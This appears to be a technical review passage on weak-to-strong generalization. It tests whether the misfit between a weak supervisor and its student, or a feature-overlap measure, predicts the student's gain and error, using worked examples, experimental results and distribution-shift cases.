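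The rule picks the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picks the student of the 32-wide supervisor, and that student's error is 30% higher than the best student's. Spearman's rank correlation between score and error is 0.93 on Lipop, 0.64 on ESOL and 0.57 on FreeSolv (calculated before rounding). This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With only eight supervisors, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be at least 0.57 about 8% of the time.

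The supervisor's width, which requires no labels or training, does about as well. Ranking the students by their supervisor's width gives correlations of 0.76, 0.93 and 0.93. Always choosing the widest supervisor selects the same students on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv. The supervisor's error alone is a more important baseline, but the published tables list only that error minus the misfit, so they don't show whether subtracting the misfit improved the ranking.

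Because the misfit exceeded the gain in every case, all 24 student errors are higher than their scores, which the theory treats as upper bounds on those errors, apart from error terms. Five of the scores are negative. The scores can still rank the supervisors correctly if the gap between error and score is similar for all of them. On Lipop the gap is always small, but on ESOL it varies so much that the rule ranks the 12-wide supervisor above the 24-wide one, although the 12-wide supervisor's student has twice the error.

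### The labels that the rule needs

Calculating the score requires the supervisor's true error, and therefore true labels. Anyone who has those labels can measure each student's error directly, without assuming anything about realizability or convexity. The rule saves labels only in unusual cases, such as when a supplier has published a supervisor's error on the same kind of data but not the labels themselves.

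Ranking supervisors by misfit alone would avoid this problem, but it can fail even when gain equals misfit exactly. Suppose outputs have two coordinates, errors are sums of squares, and the head can fit only the first coordinate. Supervisor A outputs (1, 2) and supervisor B outputs (3, 1), so their students output (1, 0) and (3, 0). The misfit is 4 for A and 1 for B.

| Truth | Gain over A | Gain over B | Error of A's student | Error of B's student |
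|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In both rows, misfit correctly predicts how much each student improves on its supervisor, but A's student is better in the first row and B's is better in the second. Li and Cai prove more generally that, under realizability, unlabelled data determine every gain but may not determine which supervisor to use. Charikar and colleagues raise the possibility of looking for supervisors that produce large misfits. In the second row, this would select A's student, which is the worse one, because its gain is large only because A was so inaccurate.

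A supervisor's accuracy doesn't reliably predict its value to the student either, since a student may copy most of one supervisor's errors but few of another's. In a synthetic test by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between accuracy and value was 0.70 when the errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

A few true labels can settle the choice. For two students with outputs $s_1$ and $s_2$, the difference in squared error is

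$$\mathbb{E}[s_1^2]-\mathbb{E}[s_2^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,(s_1-s_2)].$$

The first two terms need no labels, so labels are needed only to estimate one average. For linear students that share a representation, Li and Cai also consider training on a weighted mixture of several supervisors' labels. They show that choosing the weights with $n$ true labels adds at most $v^2k/n$ to the expected error, if unlabelled data are unlimited. $v^2$ is an upper limit on the mean squared label at any input, and $k$ is the number of independent differences between the students, which is less than the number of supervisors. With four supervisors, 300 labels and $v^2=1$, the increase is at most 0.01, however many features the student has.

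Establishing whether each student beats its own supervisor takes more labels, especially if the gains are small. Halving a gain roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to determine its sign. The number of supervisors matters less. In one of their simulations, getting every sign right 90% of the time took 175 labels for two supervisors and 749 labels for 256 supervisors, even though each supervisor required different information about the truth.

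### Ranking students under one supervisor

Misfit is more useful when the supervisor is fixed and the choice is between students. The supervisor's error is then the same unknown number for all of them, so if gain equals misfit, the student with the most misfit has the lowest error. This ranking needs no true labels, but it does need the following conditions:

- Every student can express the truth with some setting of its head.
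- Every student has reached the minimum of its training loss, with enough weak labels for that minimum to hold on fresh inputs.
- The gain equals the misfit, as it does for unrestricted linear heads with squared error. A theorem that only makes the gain at least the misfit would allow one student to have a misfit of 0.3 and a gain of 0.3, and another to have a misfit of 0.2 and a gain of 0.5.

The ranking can fail badly without the first condition. For an unrestricted linear head, the misfit is $\mathbb{E}[w^2]-\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, which is largest when the student always outputs zero. A student whose features are unrelated to the task would therefore rank first.

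If the features are merely imperfect, the range given earlier for the gain, misfit $\pm\,2\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\text{misfit}}$, shows how large the ceiling error $\varepsilon$ can be before ranking students by misfit becomes unreliable. Suppose two students have misfits of 0.30 and 0.20. If each has a ceiling error of 0.001, the first gains at least 0.265 and the second at most 0.228, so the ranking is right. If each has a ceiling error of 0.005, the first might gain only 0.223 and the second as much as 0.263, so even an error this small can reverse the order. Measuring the ceiling error requires true labels.

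The guarantees are weaker for classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem gives only a minimum gain, even when its assumptions hold. Xu and colleagues' inequality needs fewer assumptions but subtracts a residual that can differ between students. For example, a student with a misfit of 0.30 and a residual of 0.15 is guaranteed an average gain of 0.15, while a student with a misfit of 0.20 and a residual of 0.02 is guaranteed 0.18. The inequality also averages over many supervisors, whereas this ranking concerns a particular one.

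### How a bad supervisor raises both gain and misfit

Most plots of gain against misfit include several supervisors, which can produce a strong correlation even when misfit gives no information about the students. A worse supervisor leaves more room for gain and also tends to be further from any reasonable student, which raises the misfit.

Suppose every student has a squared error of 1, whichever supervisor it had, and its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. The misfit is then the supervisor's squared error plus 1.

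| Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

The correlation between misfit and gain and the slope of the line are both 1. But the students are all equally good, and the table would look the same if they had never trained on these supervisors' labels. The only sign of a problem is that every gain is 2 below the misfit, which would be hard to see on a plot like the one for FreeSolv. Charikar and colleagues' score would be −1 for every student.

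The correlation can even hide a relation in the opposite direction. If the students' errors also vary, independently of the supervisors' errors and with a third of their standard deviation, the correlation between misfit and gain across all pairs is 0.8. But among students of equally accurate supervisors it is −1, because the students with more misfit made more errors.

Misfit would still predict the gain well across these supervisors. But a large predicted gain mostly indicates a bad supervisor, and someone choosing a model to deploy wants the student with the lowest error.

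### What a fair test would look like

One way to separate the two explanations is to include the supervisor's error in the analysis and fit

$$\text{gain} = a + b\cdot\text{misfit} + c\cdot\text{supervisor's error}.$$

If gain equals misfit, then $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=0$. If the two models' errors are unrelated, then $a=0$, $b=-1$ and $c=2$. The data must include students with different errors to separate the effects of misfit and the supervisor's error. A regression on the table above could not separate them, because the two always rise together there.

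Holding the supervisor fixed is simpler and closer to the situation in which misfit could be useful. A good experiment would go roughly as follows:

1. Train a dozen or more students from different model families under one supervisor. Include cases where misfit and size make different predictions. Then repeat with other supervisors that have about the same error but make different mistakes.
2. Decide when to stop training without using true labels. Measure misfit on one set of fresh inputs and gain on another, since otherwise an unusual sample that makes the supervisor look bad can raise both.
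3. Fit the relation on some of the pairs, then predict the gain for pairs whose task, supervisor and student were all absent from the fit.
4. Compare the predictions with simple alternatives, such as predicting from model size or always predicting the average gain.

The results should include the slope, the intercept and the typical prediction error as well as the correlation. If three students have misfits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and gains of −0.15, −0.05 and 0.05, the correlation is perfect and the slope is 1, but two of the students are worse than their supervisor. On the essay-scoring tasks, the largest gains were about half the misfits. If that ratio held across tasks, half the misfit would be a useful forecast of the gain, but we would need tasks with true labels to establish the ratio.

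When choosing between students by misfit, the most useful measure is the extra error from deploying the student with the most misfit instead of the best one. Rank correlation can be high even if the top-ranked student makes much more error than the best one, and a mediocre correlation may not matter if the top choice is right.

The experiments so far cover only parts of this design. The molecular experiment varied the supervisor but not the student, and the GPT-2 experiments had only three students under one supervisor.

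### Predicting from features instead of outputs

The feature-overlap measure of Xue and colleagues is a rival label-free predictor. For each model, they take its representations of the $n$ inputs that the supervisor would label and keep the directions in which these vary most. They put the inner product of every pair of representations, divided by $n$, into a matrix $K$, and calculate

$$P = K\,(K+\beta I)^{-1},$$

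where $\beta$ reflects how strongly training is regularized. Multiplying a list of $n$ labels by $P$ preserves the patterns that the model can easily express and shrinks the rest. With $P_w$ for the supervisor and $P_s$ for the student, the predictor is

$$\|P_s(I-P_w)\|,$$

the largest factor by which this product can stretch any list of labels. It is near 0 if the supervisor can learn everything that the student can, and near 1 if the student can learn some pattern that the supervisor misses entirely. Under the paper's assumptions, the mean squared difference between the student and its strong ceiling is at most the square of this number times the mean squared label, plus a small term.

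Their earlier example shows how this predictor differs from misfit. In it, the supervisor's useful feature is 60% signal and the student's equals the truth. The predictor is $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63, so the student's error is at most 0.4 for labels with a variance of 1. A tighter version, using $\|P_s(I-P_w)P_s\|$, gives a bound of 0.16, which is exactly the student's error. The misfit of 0.24 equals the gain, but calculating the student's error from it also requires the supervisor's error.

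The experiments fixed the student and varied the supervisor:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three molecular datasets | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | Two ethics datasets | Linear head |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, commonsense reading | Full fine-tuning |

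The predictor correlated strongly with the student's error in all three setups. It also reflected differences between students that the supervisor's size did not explain. Some 64-wide molecular supervisors produced better students than 128-wide ones, probably because the 64-wide ones had been pretrained for longer. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, size correlated poorly with the student's error, but the predictor still correlated strongly.

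This evidence is much broader than the eight supervisors behind the misfit rule, and it concerns the student's error, which is what matters when choosing a supervisor. The predictor may work partly because more accurate supervisors have better features, but that is not a drawback here, because we couldn't measure their accuracy without labels.

The predictor also requires the user to choose $\beta$ and how many directions to keep. For the fully fine-tuned model, features from the last layer predicted less well than activations from all the layers, but finding this out required true labels. The predictor depends only on the inputs and the two models, so it has the same value for two different tasks on the same texts. It can't be used with human supervisors because it needs the supervisor's internal features, whereas misfit needs only the supervisor's answers. The experiments don't compare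 it directly with misfit, and they don't test whether it can rank students, because each setup had only one.

### Misfit on one distribution, gain on another

A student often has to work on inputs unlike those it trained on. Misfit can be measured again on the new inputs because it needs no true labels, but the theorem may no longer apply there. This is because training makes the student the closest possible match to the supervisor on average over the training distribution, and the student may not be the closest match on a different distribution.

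For example, let the input $x$ be 1 or 2 equally often, let the truth equal $x$, and let the student output $x$ times a single weight. The supervisor outputs 3 when $x$ is 1 and 3.5 when $x$ is 2. The weight that best fits the supervisor's outputs is 2, so the student outputs 2 and 4.

| Test inputs | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally often | 3.125 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
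| Only $x=1$ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only $x=2$ | 2.25 | 4 | 0.25 | −1.75 |

The student can express the truth exactly, and gain equals misfit on the original distribution. But if every new input is 2, the student does worse than its supervisor. Misfit does not predict this, whether measured on the original inputs or the new ones.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy gains carry over between datasets of chatbot comparisons. They used three datasets about helpfulness, three about harmlessness, and two pairs of models (Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen with 1.7 and 8 billion). They trained the supervisor and student on one dataset, then tested them on the other two in the same category. The study shows how well a forecast that is correct for the original dataset would hold on others, though it didn't measure misfit.

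A student's gain over its supervisor on one dataset is a weak guide to its gain on another. With ordinary training, the correlation between the gain on the original dataset and the gain on a new one is about 0.28 across the 24 combinations. Three of the twelve students did worse than their supervisors on the original dataset but beat them in five of six tests on new datasets. Under the confidence loss, a Llama student scored 2.1 points below its supervisor on its original dataset, HelpSteer3, but 8.1 and 7.6 points above it on the other two.

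Gains averaged 2.4 points on the new datasets and 1.2 on the original ones, but a student could improve on its supervisor and still do poorly. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with the ordinary loss fell from 75.7% accuracy on the original data to 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, barely better than guessing. Its supervisor fell from 74.0% to 53.0%, so the gain hardly changed, going from 1.7 points to 1.5. An almost perfect forecast of the gain could therefore have missed the drop in both models' accuracy.

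On new datasets, the students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than a strong model trained on true labels from the new dataset. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points of that gap, because strong models trained on true labels from the original dataset were already 5.2 points behind.

The label-free bound from the accounting rule still holds when the inputs change. On two-answer tasks like these, the student's accuracy on the new dataset can't be higher or lower than the supervisor's by more than their disagreement rate there. But the two models could both be close to guessing even if they rarely disagree.
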